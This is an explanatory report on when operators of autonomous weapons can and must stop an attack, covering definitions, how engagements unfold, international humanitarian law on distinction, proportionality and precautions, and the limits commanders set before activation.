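# Deciding whether to override an autonomous weapon: legal, ethical and technical criteria

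## What an override is and when an operator can use one

Once a person switches on or launches an autonomous weapon, its sensors and software determine what it attacks and when, without further human intervention. Armed forces have used such weapons for decades, chiefly against incoming missiles and rockets that fly too fast for anyone to approve each shot. Most have an operator who watches the weapon and can step in. An override is an act by which that operator changes what the weapon would otherwise do, nearly always by stopping an attack. The decision is hard because failing to stop a bad attack may let the weapon shoot down a civilian aircraft, while stopping a good one may let a missile hit a ship and kill its crew.

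### What counts as an autonomous weapon

Governments have not agreed on one definition of an autonomous weapon, but the leading definitions are similar. The U.S. Department of Defense's directive, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), covers any system that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further input from an operator. It expressly includes systems that operators can override. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) uses almost the same definition in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper reissued in 2026. A United Nations expert group that meets under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) used the words "identify, select, and engage" in its draft, the *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025). Under that draft, a weapon still counts as autonomous even if a human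 has set the target parameters, and even if its use only damages objects.

Under these definitions, an autonomous weapon's sensors measure heat, movement, shape, speed or a radar signal, and the weapon applies force when the measurements match a target profile, a generalised pattern such as the infrared signature of a type of military vehicle. The person who activated it knows what kind of target it should strike but, as the ICRC stresses, does not know which specific one, or exactly when and where. None of this requires artificial intelligence. The ICRC's definition includes landmines, because a footstep sets them off and nobody chooses the victim, but the American directive excludes them.

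With a remotely piloted drone, by contrast, a person picks the target and fires. The aircraft may navigate by itself, and its missile may home in on the object the pilot marked, but the ICRC does not count a system as autonomous if its autonomy is limited to navigation or to locking on to a target somebody has already defined.

Software that recommends targets also falls outside the definition. Such a "decision support system" may search images and propose a building to strike, but a person must then order the strike. This is the difference that matters for overrides, because no attack follows if an officer ignores a recommendation, whereas an autonomous weapon's attack goes ahead unless the operator intervenes.

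### Who can stop the weapon

Military writers describe the human role in terms of a "loop", the cycle of finding a target, deciding and firing. With a human in the loop, the weapon waits for a person to approve each attack. With a human on the loop, it attacks unless a person intervenes. This is called supervised operation, and it is the setting in which an operator can override the weapon. With the human out of the loop, nobody can intervene after activation, because the designers provided no communications link or the enemy has jammed it.

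Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, an analysis from July 2026, roughly equates "in the loop" with the American category of semi-autonomous weapons, and "on the loop" with operator-supervised autonomous weapons. A semi-autonomous weapon may engage only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as such a group, but a model of tank does not. Whether a weapon meets this condition can become unclear after launch. Just Security gives the example of a drone swarm that a brigade launches at a tank formation spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered for cover. If the drones then search the area for single tanks, it is doubtful whether a human still selected the targets, and an operator who thought the decision was over at launch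 may now have a weapon that needs supervising.

The operator's role depends on how a force uses a weapon as well as on what the weapon can do. The Altius, an American drone made by Anduril, can carry out a whole mission by itself, and Anduril has advertised it as having an operator "on the loop". But the operator makes the final decision to engage or abort, according to a 2023 interview with Anduril's chief executive cited by Just Security. By contrast, the V2U, a munition that Russia deployed in February 2025, can reportedly find, select and attack targets without an operator. Ukrainian intelligence described it as autonomous, and it can operate where radio control is impossible.

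No treaty devoted to autonomous weapons obliges a state to provide an override. The Turkish news channel Anews reported that a CCW conference in Geneva in November 2026 gave the expert group two more years of work and left open whether the result will be binding. Turkey had joined the consensus on the group's text, but with a reservation. According to a United Nations transcript, its delegation said that references to human control should not be read as requiring constant, direct control in every phase of a weapon's use. American policy does not require a human in the loop either, although *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Horowitz, 2025) points out that Pentagon officials and world leaders often cite such a requirement. The U.S. Department of Defense does encourage supervision. Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before development and again before fielding, but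 supervised weapons that protect bases, crewed vehicles and ships, or deployed drones may skip this review if they attack objects and not people.

### One engagement, stage by stage

Suppose a supervised weapon guards a military base. Its radar detects an object in the air. The software classifies the object by comparing the signal with its target profiles, and tracks it by measuring its path and predicting where it will go. The weapon has not yet chosen a target or applied force. If the designers provided the controls, an operator who knows the object is a friendly helicopter can prevent the weapon from firing on it at this stage, for instance by marking the track as friendly or barring fire into a sector of the sky.

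The weapon then selects this object as its next target. Selection begins the engagement, which is the application of force to one target, from its selection to the weapon's effect. The weapon will proceed to release unless a person prevents it. The operator can withhold fire on this target and leave the weapon free to engage others, or can switch off the whole system. Switching off is cruder because it also ends the defence against any other incoming threats, but on some systems it may be the only option.

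Release is the moment a round leaves the barrel or a missile leaves the launcher. Switching off a gun after release can only cut short the burst or prevent the next one. Whether an operator can still control a munition in flight depends on its design. A bullet can't be steered, but a missile or drone that accepts commands over a working radio link may allow an abort, which means stopping or diverting the munition after release. A diverted warhead still has to come down somewhere, and an operator who redirects it to a second target has in effect ordered a new attack, with very little time to check what is there. After impact, the operator can only prevent a repetition, which may matter a good deal if the weapon has misclassified a whole group of objects in the same way.

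The last abort point is the latest moment at which a command can still prevent the weapon's effect on the target. For a gun, it is just before firing. For a munition that accepts commands in flight, it is later, though seldom at impact. The Switchblade 600, for example, is an American loitering munition, a drone with a built-in warhead that can wait in the air for a target. Operators of earlier versions largely piloted it by hand and, according to Just Security, had to give up control only at the final dive, so their last abort point was the start of the dive. The point also depends on conditions, and once an enemy jams the link, it has already passed. Because a command needs time to arrive and take effect, the operator has to decide before the last abort point.

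A weapon may also stop automatically, without an operator's override. Under the American directive, a system that cannot complete an engagement within the time and area its commander intended must end the engagement or obtain further input from the operator. If it requests input, the operator is back in the loop while the request is pending, and the weapon should no longer attack if the operator does not respond.

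### Stopping and forcing

An operator may also want a forcing override, which makes the weapon engage a target it would not otherwise attack, for example when the software has classified an approaching aircraft as civilian but the operator is convinced that it is hostile. The word "override" alone usually means the stopping kind. The American definition of an operator-supervised weapon mentions only that kind, so a weapon can meet it if operators can "intervene and terminate engagements" before the damage becomes unacceptable, even if they have no way to force an attack.

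An operator should want much stronger evidence before forcing an attack than before stopping one, at least where holding fire was protecting civilians. A stopping override prevents a use of force, and if the operator is wrong, whatever that force would have protected or achieved is lost. A forcing override adds a use of force against something the machine's own checks had passed over, so if the operator is wrong, the override itself causes the harm. The operator has also selected the target, which means the weapon is not operating autonomously in that engagement and nobody can attribute the choice to the software.

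### Where operators can override today

Most of these weapons are defensive. Warships, for example, carry close-in weapon systems, which are rapid-firing guns that engage missiles in the last part of their flight. Laurent Gisel, who heads the ICRC's weapons unit, told the news agency AFP that crews oversee naval missile defence systems but do not approve each strike (*Red Cross calls for binding rules on autonomous weapons*, Head Topics). He thought the risks were relatively limited on the high seas, against missiles with identifiable signatures.

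On land, the American C-RAM (Counter-Rocket, Artillery, and Mortar) protects bases in a similar way. An expert explained how it works at a 2016 ICRC meeting, documented in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016). The command computer constantly receives updated flight paths for civilian and friendly aircraft and uses them to calculate the zones in which the system will fire. The commander decides when to activate the system, supervises it, and can deactivate it at any time to stop an attack. Rounds that miss destroy themselves, which protects people below but is not an abort, because no operator commands it. When participants asked whether the system's speed left a human enough time to intervene, the expert replied that it operated for limited periods. That reduces the opportunities for error, but it does not show that a commander could stop a particular shot. The expert also reported no known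 collateral damage in 11 years, which may be due as much to well-drawn zones as to supervision.

Another speaker said that Iron Dome, Israel's defence against short-range rockets, intercepted almost 90 per cent of its targets but had sometimes misidentified friendly aircraft as potential threats. An alert operator might catch such an error. Trophy, an active protection system for tanks and other armoured vehicles, gives an operator less chance to intervene. Its radar detects a rocket-propelled grenade, the computer calculates whether the grenade would hit the vehicle, and if so the system fires small metal balls at it. The ICRC lists active protection among the systems whose users can cancel or suspend an attack, but when a grenade is fired from across a street, the useful decision is probably whether to have the system on at all.

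Loitering munitions are the main offensive type, and the degree of human control varies more among them than among other types. The Israeli Harpy could detect and attack enemy radars by itself from the early 1990s, whereas a human piloted the early Switchblade for nearly the whole flight. Readers therefore cannot tell from the label "loitering munition" whether an operator can call the weapon off.

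### Present practice and the pressure on it

According to the ICRC, armed forces currently use autonomous weapons typically only against missiles and other projectiles, radars or warships, which are military by nature. They use most of these weapons only where civilians are absent or where barriers keep them out. Many of the weapons are fixed in place, and almost all have an operator who supervises in real time and can intervene. Mines are the main exception.

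The ICRC's account is more credible because the organization is campaigning for new treaty rules and has no motive to make current practice look safe. But the evidence for it is limited. The ICRC cites a 2015 working paper to support its statement that crews can cancel attacks by ship guns and active protection systems, and armed forces publish little about individual attacks. Anews also cautioned in November 2026 that public information does not always establish how much a human was involved.

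The ICRC names three developments that are loosening these limits: the spread of AI into targeting, the development of swarms, and use against more kinds of targets and in more situations, including by offensive weapons such as loitering munitions. Gisel gives the example of a munition that searches for an enemy radar and dives onto one standing on infrastructure that civilians also use. The radar matches the target profile, but the strike is dangerous because of the radar's surroundings, which the profile does not describe.

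American planning is moving in the same direction. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a report by Bloomberg journalists who reviewed the unpublished text, the US military revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 and now foresees systems in which AI initiates actions and humans monitor them. A Pentagon official told the journalists that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Both can be true, since the official was describing current practice and the doctrine covers future systems. But if humans monitor attacks instead of approving them, the override becomes the last human check before the weapon strikes. The White House has also told the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09, so the American categories may change. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Pentagon Seeks To Advance Autonomous Warfare Through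 Project Agincourt* (2026), US Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered preparations in September 2026 for an Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027. That order concerns investment and organisation, and would bring more such weapons into service.

The operator of a munition over a town constantly has to ask what else an object might be, a question that seldom arises for a gun crew at sea watching for objects that fly like missiles. The answer can also change after activation, when a soldier surrenders or a family drives into the area. The law requires people to cancel some attacks, but stopping every doubtful one is not a solution. The U.S. Department of Defense notes in its directive that reducing failures to an acceptable level does not mean never engaging targets. The operator needs to know which facts should lead them to stop the weapon and which to let it continue.

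## When the law requires an attack to be stopped

Suppose a force launches a loitering munition over a road where enemy soldiers travel in ordinary utility trucks. Its target profile is the shape and heat of that type of truck. The munition sends video to an operator, who can call it off until it begins its final dive. It selects a truck, and the operator sees children and bundles of household goods on the screen. The ICRC uses such trucks to show where autonomous weapons are most likely to go wrong, because soldiers and fleeing civilians drive vehicles of the same shape.

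The operator must stop this attack. The main rule is Article 57(2)(b) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. More than 170 states have joined it, though the United States has not. A very similar rule, which the ICRC lists as Rule 19 of customary law, also binds states outside the treaty. Customary law consists of what states consistently do because they believe the law obliges them to. In harder cases than a truck full of children, an operator needs to know what the rule protects and how sure they have to be.

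### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

Distinction means that an attacker may aim only at enemy fighters and military objectives. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting. An object is a military objective if it contributes effectively to military action and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it would bring a definite military advantage at the time. Tanks, warships and military radars contribute by their nature. Other objects contribute because of their location, or because of how the enemy uses them or intends to use them. The ICRC's examples are a hill, a hotel that temporarily houses troops and a bridge that enemy forces are about to cross. Objects like these can change status within the hour. For example, a civilian truck that an army borrows to carry soldiers to the front is a military objective only while it does that work.

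Under the proportionality rule, an attack on a military objective is still unlawful if the attacker expects harm to civilians that would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Some attacks that will kill civilians are therefore lawful. There is no formula for deciding what is excessive, and the advantage varies with the state of the war. Schmitt and Thurnher (2013), in *Out of the Loop*, give the example of an attack on a command post that will probably kill five civilians. Early in a conflict, the attack may bring a large advantage. When the enemy's forces are in disarray and close to defeat, it brings much less, and five deaths may be excessive.

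Precautions are the practical steps an attacker takes to follow the other two principles. The attacker must check that the target is a military objective, choose weapons and tactics that spare civilians, and warn civilians where circumstances permit. If several targets would bring a similar advantage, the attacker must choose the one that endangers civilians least. The attacker must also stop an attack that turns out to be wrong, and this precaution concerns the operator most directly.

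### What Article 57(2)(b) requires

Under the treaty, an attack "shall be cancelled or suspended" in certain circumstances. Cancelling an attack means abandoning it, while suspending it means pausing it so that somebody can check. An operator whose munition can circle for another ten minutes can suspend the attack on the truck and look again from a different angle. If the weapon can't circle or has too little fuel, the operator can only cancel. Rule 19 is worded slightly differently and requires the parties to do "everything feasible" to cancel or suspend an attack. The difference probably matters little, since no court would convict an operator for failing to stop an attack that could not be stopped. But the customary wording makes it clearer that the duty covers the effort as well as the outcome.

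The duty arises when it "becomes apparent" that something is wrong. An attacker who had good grounds at the start and has learned nothing new need not stop. The British military manual gives the example of an enemy headquarters that ceases to be a military objective once the unit has moved elsewhere. Whoever is carrying out the attack must stop when they learn of the move. An operator cannot avoid the duty by refusing to look, for example by minimising a video window that would have shown children. According to the ICRC, the people responsible must collect and analyse information up to the launch and, as far as feasible, during the attack. The aid organisation Diakonia likewise states in *IHL principle of precautions in attack* that parties cannot rely only on earlier estimates of civilian harm and must take account of changes on the ground.

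One ground for stopping an attack is that the target is not a military objective. If the truck carries only civilians and their belongings, the operator must stop without considering proportionality, however valuable a troop truck would have been as a target. If an army were instead evacuating the civilians in one of its own armoured personnel carriers, the operator would have to apply the proportionality rule, because that vehicle is military by nature and probably remains a military objective even with children inside.

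An attack must also be stopped if the target has special protection, as hospitals, ambulances and medical aircraft do. For crews of air-defence weapons, the important rules are those on medical aircraft. Near the front line, a medical aircraft that flies without the enemy's prior agreement does so at its own risk, but under Article 26 the enemy must respect it after recognising it as medical. Under Article 27, if a medical aircraft strays over territory that the enemy controls, the enemy must make all reasonable efforts to order it to land and give it time to obey before attacking. A weapon that fires at anything matching a helicopter's radar signal does neither, so its operator has to hold fire long enough for somebody to give the order and for the aircraft to obey.

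The last ground is that the expected civilian harm has become excessive. Suppose the truck does carry soldiers, but it has stopped beside a queue outside a bakery. The operator can estimate how many people are in the queue, but the military advantage of destroying the truck is harder to judge because it depends on the commander's plan. Several states, including Britain, France and Germany, hold that the advantage must be judged for the attack as a whole, not for each part. The ICRC accepts this within limits. If a force sends loitering munitions against several radars as part of one operation to break an air-defence system, it may count what each strike contributes to that result, but it must judge unconnected strikes separately. An operator who sees only one radar cannot tell which case applies unless somebody has explained the plan.

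Schmitt and Thurnher suggest that commanders could set a ceiling on civilian harm for each type of target and program it into the weapon. They think a ceiling of one civilian per enemy tank would generally be reasonable in intense fighting. It would have to be very conservative or adjustable as the situation changed. Human Rights Watch had argued the year before that nobody can reduce proportionality to a balance of numbers. But a ceiling may be more useful to a human operator than to a machine, because the operator can pause and think when expected harm reaches it, and can still stop the attack below it when the target has plainly lost its value.

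### People who have surrendered or cannot fight

Soldiers are lawful targets until they are hors de combat (out of the fight). Under Article 41, this covers people who are in the enemy's power, who clearly express an intention to surrender, or who are unconscious or so badly wounded or sick that they cannot defend themselves. Attacking them is forbidden whatever the military advantage, as long as they commit no hostile act and do not try to escape. The ban also covers people whom the attacker should have recognised as hors de combat in the circumstances, so an operator cannot use failing to notice raised hands in clear view as a defence.

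Article 42 similarly prohibits attacking anyone who parachutes from an aircraft in distress. Once on enemy-held ground, that person must have a chance to surrender, unless they are plainly committing a hostile act. These protections do not cover paratroopers. A sensor may be unable to tell a parachuting pilot from a paratrooper, but an operator who has just watched the weapon hit the aircraft knows that the person is more likely to be a pilot.

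Even people find surrender difficult to recognise. The ICRC points out that there is no single legally agreed way to surrender. Belgium and France are among the states that take a white flag as surrender, whereas Canada and the United States take it as a wish to negotiate. A soldier laying down a rifle and a soldier about to shoulder one make similar movements. Wounded people may lie still, wave incoherently or crawl towards the enemy for help. Their status may change within seconds, and a target profile written weeks earlier cannot cover every case. The ICRC thinks a force might breach the separate ban on fighting in a way that leaves no survivors if it attacked people with swarms of weapons that could not recognise such signs.

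These rules also apply to the truck on the road. Suppose it did carry soldiers and the first munition has wrecked it. A second munition, with a profile for human figures, now selects the men lying beside the wreck. The first attack was lawful, but that does not justify the second. The operator has to assess whether these men can still fight, and must stop the munition if they are unconscious or holding up their hands.

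### How much doubt is too much

Often the operator cannot tell who is in the truck. The Protocol has two presumptions for cases of doubt. Under Article 50, an attacker who is unsure whether a person is a civilian must treat that person as one. Article 52 covers objects that normally serve civilian purposes, such as houses and schools. An attacker who is unsure whether the enemy is using such an object for military action must presume that it is not. This rule would normally cover a utility truck, but not a warship or an incoming missile.

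Neither article defines how much doubt triggers the presumption. According to a commentary the Red Cross published in 1987, attackers should seek more information even if the doubt is slight. Many military lawyers reject that as unrealistic because intelligence in war is rarely complete. Schmitt and Thurnher set the threshold at the degree of doubt that would make a reasonable attacker hesitate in the same circumstances. Such an attacker would consider the value of the target, the danger to friendly forces and whether another chance to attack will come.

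*Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) surveys military manuals and shows that national standards differ. Norway allows an attack if the target is more likely than not to be lawful. France and Spain ask for "reasonable certainty". Britain gives the benefit of the doubt only where the doubt is "substantial". An operator who thinks it slightly more likely than not that the truck carries soldiers could let the attack continue under the Norwegian standard, but would have to stop it under the French one. Two operators in a coalition could therefore look at the same picture and make opposite decisions, each following their own country's manual.

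Earlier editions of the US *Law of War Manual* denied that customary law contains any presumption of civilian status. The July 2023 revision moved closer to other states by requiring commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. The United States still requires a good-faith belief, whereas other states require a set degree of certainty. The manual rules out attacks based on "mere speculation" and states that being a male of military age does not by itself make someone a target.

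Sari, an international lawyer at the University of Exeter, thinks the certainty an attacker needs depends on what the attack would achieve and the harm a wrong identification would cause, so no single threshold suits every attack. This reasoning also fits the operator's decision. If an object is flying at a ship at missile speed, waiting may kill the whole crew, and few civilian objects move that way. An attack on a truck on a road can usually wait ten minutes, and many civilians drive trucks. The operator should therefore stop the attack on the truck at a level of doubt that would not justify stopping the ship's guns.

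The presumptions also affect how an operator should read "becomes apparent". The sounder reading is that serious doubt about a target no human has checked is itself a reason to suspend the attack. An operator can fairly wait for proof that a target is civilian when a person has already checked that particular target and found it lawful. With an autonomous weapon, usually nobody has done so, and waiting for proof that a truck's passengers are civilians would deny the truck the benefit of the doubt that Article 52 gives it.

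### What is feasible in a few seconds

The law requires attackers to do what is feasible, meaning what is practicable in the circumstances at the time, taking into account both humanitarian and military considerations. According to Sari, one proposal for the Protocol would have required attackers to "ensure" that their targets were military objectives. Britain objected that this was an unrealistic absolute obligation, and the drafting conference settled on feasibility. An attacker therefore has a duty to make the effort, and a mistake does not by itself prove a breach.

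Military considerations include the risk to friendly forces and other demands on scarce reconnaissance aircraft. The ICRC's online casebook adds the availability of alternatives and the need to keep certain weapons for later, more important targets. Another factor it lists is whether the extra safety for one's own forces is in proportion to the extra danger for civilians. A commander may consider the crew's safety but may not treat it as outweighing everything else.

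What this requires of an operator depends heavily on the consequences of waiting. If the munition can circle, it is feasible to zoom in, switch to another sensor or call a unit that can see the road. With eight seconds until the final dive, it may be feasible only to look at the picture and press a button. The operator has no duty to consult lawyers in that time, but looking at the picture takes one second, and if it shows children, stopping the attack is also feasible.

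A force cannot use a shortage of time as an excuse if it created the shortage. In the ICRC's view, using an autonomous weapon does not justify omitting a precaution that would have been feasible with another weapon. If the weapon acts too fast for anyone to intervene, the question is whether a slower one would have worked. Schmitt and Thurnher, who are much more favorable to these weapons, reach a similar conclusion. They say an attacker must make full use of the weapon's own sensors, and may not rely on the weapon alone if outside help, such as a drone that first narrows down the enemy's location, would measurably improve identification and is militarily feasible. Sending the drone is not feasible if it would be at too much risk or could protect more civilians elsewhere.

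### How courts judge the decision afterwards

A court that reviews the decision must judge it by the situation as it appeared to the operator at the time, without hindsight. Lawyers call this the Rendulic rule, after the German general Lothar Rendulic. In 1944 he ordered his troops to destroy houses and other property across northern Norway as they retreated, because he wrongly believed that Soviet forces were close behind. The destruction proved unnecessary, but an American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted him on this charge in 1948, while convicting him of other crimes. It held that he could honestly have concluded, from what he knew then, that military necessity was urgent.

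An honest belief is not enough under the later cases. Stanislav Galić commanded Bosnian Serb forces that shelled and sniped at Sarajevo. In its 2003 judgment against him, the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia treated an attack as disproportionate if a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, making reasonable use of the information available, could have expected excessive civilian casualties. Sari cites a similar test for whether an object is civilian or military, from the 2019 appeal of the Bosnian Serb leader Radovan Karadžić. The judges asked whether the attacker could reasonably have believed, on the information available, that the enemy was using the object for military action.

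In the road example, an operator may pass these tests even if the decision killed children, or fail them even if it killed nobody. If the camera showed only a hot rectangle, and reliable reports placed troops in trucks on that road, the operator who let the attack continue may have acted lawfully. If the picture was clear but the operator never looked at it, the belief that soldiers were inside was unreasonable, even if it was honest. A vague possibility that soldiers were there would not make the belief reasonable either. When the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia tried the Yugoslav general Pavle Strugar over the shelling of Dubrovnik's Old Town, it examined whether any credible intelligence placed enemy forces at the targets, and found none.

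The same protection from hindsight applies to an operator who stops an attack and turns out to have been mistaken about the target. Even if the bundles were ammunition and the small figures were soldiers sitting down, the decision to stop was correct if it was reasonable given what the screen showed.

### Who has to act

Article 57 places the duty to verify targets on "those who plan or decide upon" an attack, but its paragraph on cancelling an attack doesn't specify who must do so. At the conference, Switzerland and Austria argued that only senior commanders could realistically carry out these duties, and Switzerland entered a reservation to that effect, which it withdrew in 2005. State practice has since moved away from that view. Sari reports that the British manual extends responsibility from commanders-in-chief down to individual soldiers who open fire on their own initiative. The test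 is whether the person has any discretion in how to carry out the attack.

A supervising operator with a working abort button and permission to use it has the discretion to stop an attack. The drafting history supports this reading. A 1973 commentary on the draft treaty treated the people who launch an attack separately from those who plan it, because the planners' observations may prove partly wrong and the situation may have changed completely. The operator of an autonomous weapon is often the only person who can see that the situation has changed.

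The planner must find out who uses the road and tell the operator. The commander decides whether to activate the weapon there and for how long. Neither can leave all the responsibility to the operator. The operator cannot use the commander's approval as an excuse either, because, as Schmitt and Thurnher note, a commander's decision does not relieve others of their own responsibility. They also note that subordinates must disobey a manifestly unlawful order. An order to let the munition hit a truck visibly full of children would be manifestly unlawful.

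The case is harder when an operator may watch and report but needs a superior's consent to stop the weapon. That operator can fulfil the duty only by reporting at once, and someone with authority must be reachable while the attack can still be aborted. If nobody with authority can answer in time, whoever set up the chain of command is at fault.

### When an attack begins

Lawyers disagree about when the attack on the truck started. The Protocol defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or defence. The start is usually clear when a soldier fires a rifle, because the soldier picks a target and shoots within moments, but hours may pass between a person activating an autonomous weapon and the weapon striking.

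The ICRC holds that each strike by an autonomous weapon is a separate attack, but that all of these attacks begin when a person activates the weapon. It argues that humans must make the legal assessments and can make them only before activation, because afterwards the weapon acts without them. It supports this with the law on landmines, under which several rules that usually govern attacks apply from the moment a soldier lays the mine. On this view, the user must therefore assess every possible strike in advance, across the whole area and for the whole time the weapon is active, and must allow for any change that a person could reasonably foresee.

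Sari concludes that the duty to verify targets continues after a weapon is activated. He divides the duty into four parts: gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding whether a thing is legally a military objective, and confirming that the particular thing about to be hit is the one judged to be a military objective. Before launch, the force can decide that troop trucks are military objectives, but it cannot confirm that a particular truck is a troop truck, because the munition has not yet found it. Sari also relies on the treaty's wording, which requires verification of "the objectives to be attacked", and on the courts' practice of examining specific targets rather than categories. Proportionality must also be assessed later, because nobody can estimate the harm around a target whose location is unknown.

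He also sees a contradiction in the ICRC's position. If only humans may make these assessments, and humans cannot complete them before activation, then no autonomous weapon could be lawful, which the ICRC does not claim. He resolves this by arguing that the law does not require humans to make the assessments, so a machine may make them if it does so well enough. Some lawyers reject that argument and accept that these weapons are unlawful.

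Supervised weapons allow a middle position that neither side fully develops, because an operator can look at the particular truck after the munition has found it. The ICRC's argument that all assessment must come first is therefore strongest for weapons that nobody supervises. But failing to object to a target does not amount to verifying it, especially if the weapon showed it to the operator for two seconds among twenty others.

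The choice of view changes what the operator has to do. If the attack began at activation, the user's advance assessment had to cover every truck on the road, and the operator watches for facts it did not allow for. The override is then a safeguard, and using it cannot make an unlawful activation lawful. The ICRC says that activating a weapon against a type of military vehicle, where civilian vehicles could reasonably be expected to trigger it, is already an indiscriminate attack. If refugees were known to use the road, the force broke the law before the munition found a target, and the operator should switch the whole weapon off instead of vetoing strikes on individual trucks.

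If each strike is its own attack, every target needs a new legal assessment. A person or the weapon has to establish, for example, that a truck carries soldiers and that striking it would not cause excessive civilian harm. Sari describes three ways to arrange this. The weapon can send its data to a human for assessment, which slows the weapon down. The weapon can make the assessment itself, although most of the lawyers Sari cites think present systems cannot assess proportionality. Or the designers can program the weapon to break off whenever civilians might be at risk, which makes it much less useful.

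How much the operator still has to do depends on the target profile. Sari compares the Harpy, which attacks radars, with a weapon modelled on the SPICE-250, an Israeli guided bomb that recognises targets by their learned appearance. The Harpy looks for the signal of a hostile radar, and that signal is what makes the radar a target. Appearance is only an indirect sign of the legally relevant facts, and a poor one for trucks, because a truck's outline does not show whether its passengers are soldiers, so the operator of a truck-hunting munition has to determine that.

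The second, strike-by-strike view describes the operator's task more accurately, but it also lets a force postpone the hardest question until the least time remains. The first view prevents that, though commanders must still think ahead under the second. On either view, an operator who sees the children before the last abort point has to stop the munition.

### Does the law require an override to exist?

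The Protocol does not explicitly require a force to build in a way to abort an attack, but the ICRC derives something close to that requirement from the rules on precautions. Those rules require attackers to cancel attacks that prove unlawful and to choose weapons that keep civilian harm to a minimum. The ICRC reasons that a force choosing between two autonomous weapons may therefore have to take the one that allows rapid intervention, or even use a weapon that is not autonomous, if that would spare civilians and is feasible. It also says that designers need to build autonomous weapons so that a user can monitor and deactivate them in time, but it allows an exception for weapons that destroy or neutralise themselves. So even the ICRC does not treat an override as an absolute condition of lawfulness.

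Schmitt and Thurnher, who both taught at the US Naval War College, oppose a ban on autonomous weapons but accept much of the first step. They argue that a force may not use an autonomous weapon if a human-controlled one would probably cause less civilian harm without lowering the chance of success or putting its operator at significant risk. But an autonomous weapon may cause less civilian harm if it has better sensors or copes better in a fast and dangerous setting, and insisting on human control would then lead to more civilian deaths. Their comparisons were hypothetical, because they wrote in 2013, when they believed that no fully autonomous weapon had got past the design stage, but the legal test does not depend on whether such weapons existed then.

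A third approach starts from the people who bear the legal duties. In *Minimum levels of human intervention in autonomous attacks*, a summary of a 2022 article, McFarland argues that the law sets no particular type or degree of intervention, but that people must be able to intervene enough to meet their obligations in the operation. They therefore need enough information about the attack and enough ability to change the weapon's behaviour. He treats this as managing risk, including the risk that a weapon keeps repeating an error because nobody can interrupt it. He also concedes that armed forces have long used weapons they cannot recall, such as missiles that cannot be guided in flight and mines left unattended for years. An absolute right to intervene would make much of that practice unlawful.

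States have not accepted a general duty either. In the United Nations expert group, several delegations objected that "context-appropriate human judgement and control" does not clearly reflect any existing rule. According to Sari, even the group's chair described it as specific to autonomous weapons, and as a means of ensuring compliance more than an obligation under present law. Sari thinks that, other things being equal, humans must take part in verification when they can do it with more confidence than the machine. If involving them would delay the attack until it had no military value, he thinks the law allows the machine to do all the verification, provided it is good enough.

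Existing law therefore contains no general right to an override, but in many situations it leads to a duty to provide one. In an attack on the road, a munition that can be stopped after launch would plainly protect civilians better than one that can't. If the force has both, and the radio link does not endanger the mission, it must use the one it can stop. Jamming weakens that argument because the override may no longer work and the link may expose the crew, but it does not make it any easier to distinguish soldiers from refugees. If the only available munition cannot be stopped after launch, and families are likely to use the road, the force must not launch it.

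## What must be settled before the weapon is activated

The commander should make most of the decision before activation, when there may be a whole day to consult maps, intelligence officers and a lawyer. Once the munition is over a road, its operator may have eight seconds to judge a truck. The commander has to settle what the weapon may attack, where, for how long and how often, when the operator must stop it, who may start it again, and what it does if the radio link fails. Each limit removes cases that the operator would otherwise have to catch. For example, a munition that can't leave a stretch of empty desert will not hit a school bus in town, even if its operator fails to intervene.

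The day before an attack, the commander can find out whether the enemy moves troops in a given type of truck and whether and when civilians use the road, although nobody can know then whether children will be in a particular truck. If civilians use the road all day, the right decision may be to send a different weapon.

### What the weapon may attack

Restricting the types of target usually helps most. If the target profile covers only tanks, the munition does not attack trucks, so refugees in trucks are much safer without the operator having to do anything. But it also does not attack trucks carrying soldiers, and an enemy who notices this will move more soldiers by truck.

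The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes that forces use autonomous weapons only against objects that are military by nature, such as tanks. It illustrates the risk of allowing other targets with a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while but is carrying civilians again when the weapon strikes. Under this restriction, the operator rarely has to work out who is using a vehicle and can concentrate on who is near it, which a camera is better at showing. Civilians can still be at risk, for example when a tank is parked beside a school.

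An order should also make clear whether a person has picked out the specific targets or only a category. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair of the UN expert group made the same distinction between a formation and a category on 4 September 2026 as American policy does. An order to attack "tanks" covers targets that nobody has looked at. If the order is instead to attack six tanks that a drone filmed at a crossroads, somebody has looked at them, and the operator mainly has to confirm that these are the same six.

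Some software could also adjust its target profile during the mission, which might help when the enemy starts covering tanks with branches and the original profile no longer matches. But testers measured the original software's error rate, and operators trained with that software. If the profile changes in flight, the test results and training may no longer apply. The expert group, the GGE on LAWS, proposed in its December 2025 draft that a weapon should not be able to change its mission parameters significantly without human intervention, including through real-time machine learning. A force can still collect data during a mission, then update and test the software before the next one.

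### Where, for how long and how often

A munition that may search within two kilometres of a point covers about 13 square kilometres. If the commander doubles the distance, it covers about 50, and the staff have four times as much ground to check for hospitals, camps and busy roads. Suppose there are two civilian trucks per square kilometre, and the software mistakes one in 20 for a military vehicle. On average, the operator would have to catch about one wrong target in the smaller area and about five in the larger one. A commander who doesn't know where the enemy is may still need the larger area, but can exclude villages from it.

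The commander's information also gets old. A road that is empty at four in the morning may be full at eight. But a mobile missile launcher may hide for hours, and a munition that can wait for it may succeed where repeated short flights would fail. The commander can set the attack period separately from the flight time, for example by letting the munition fly for three hours but attack only during the first 30 minutes. Somebody would have to look at the road again before the attack period could be extended.

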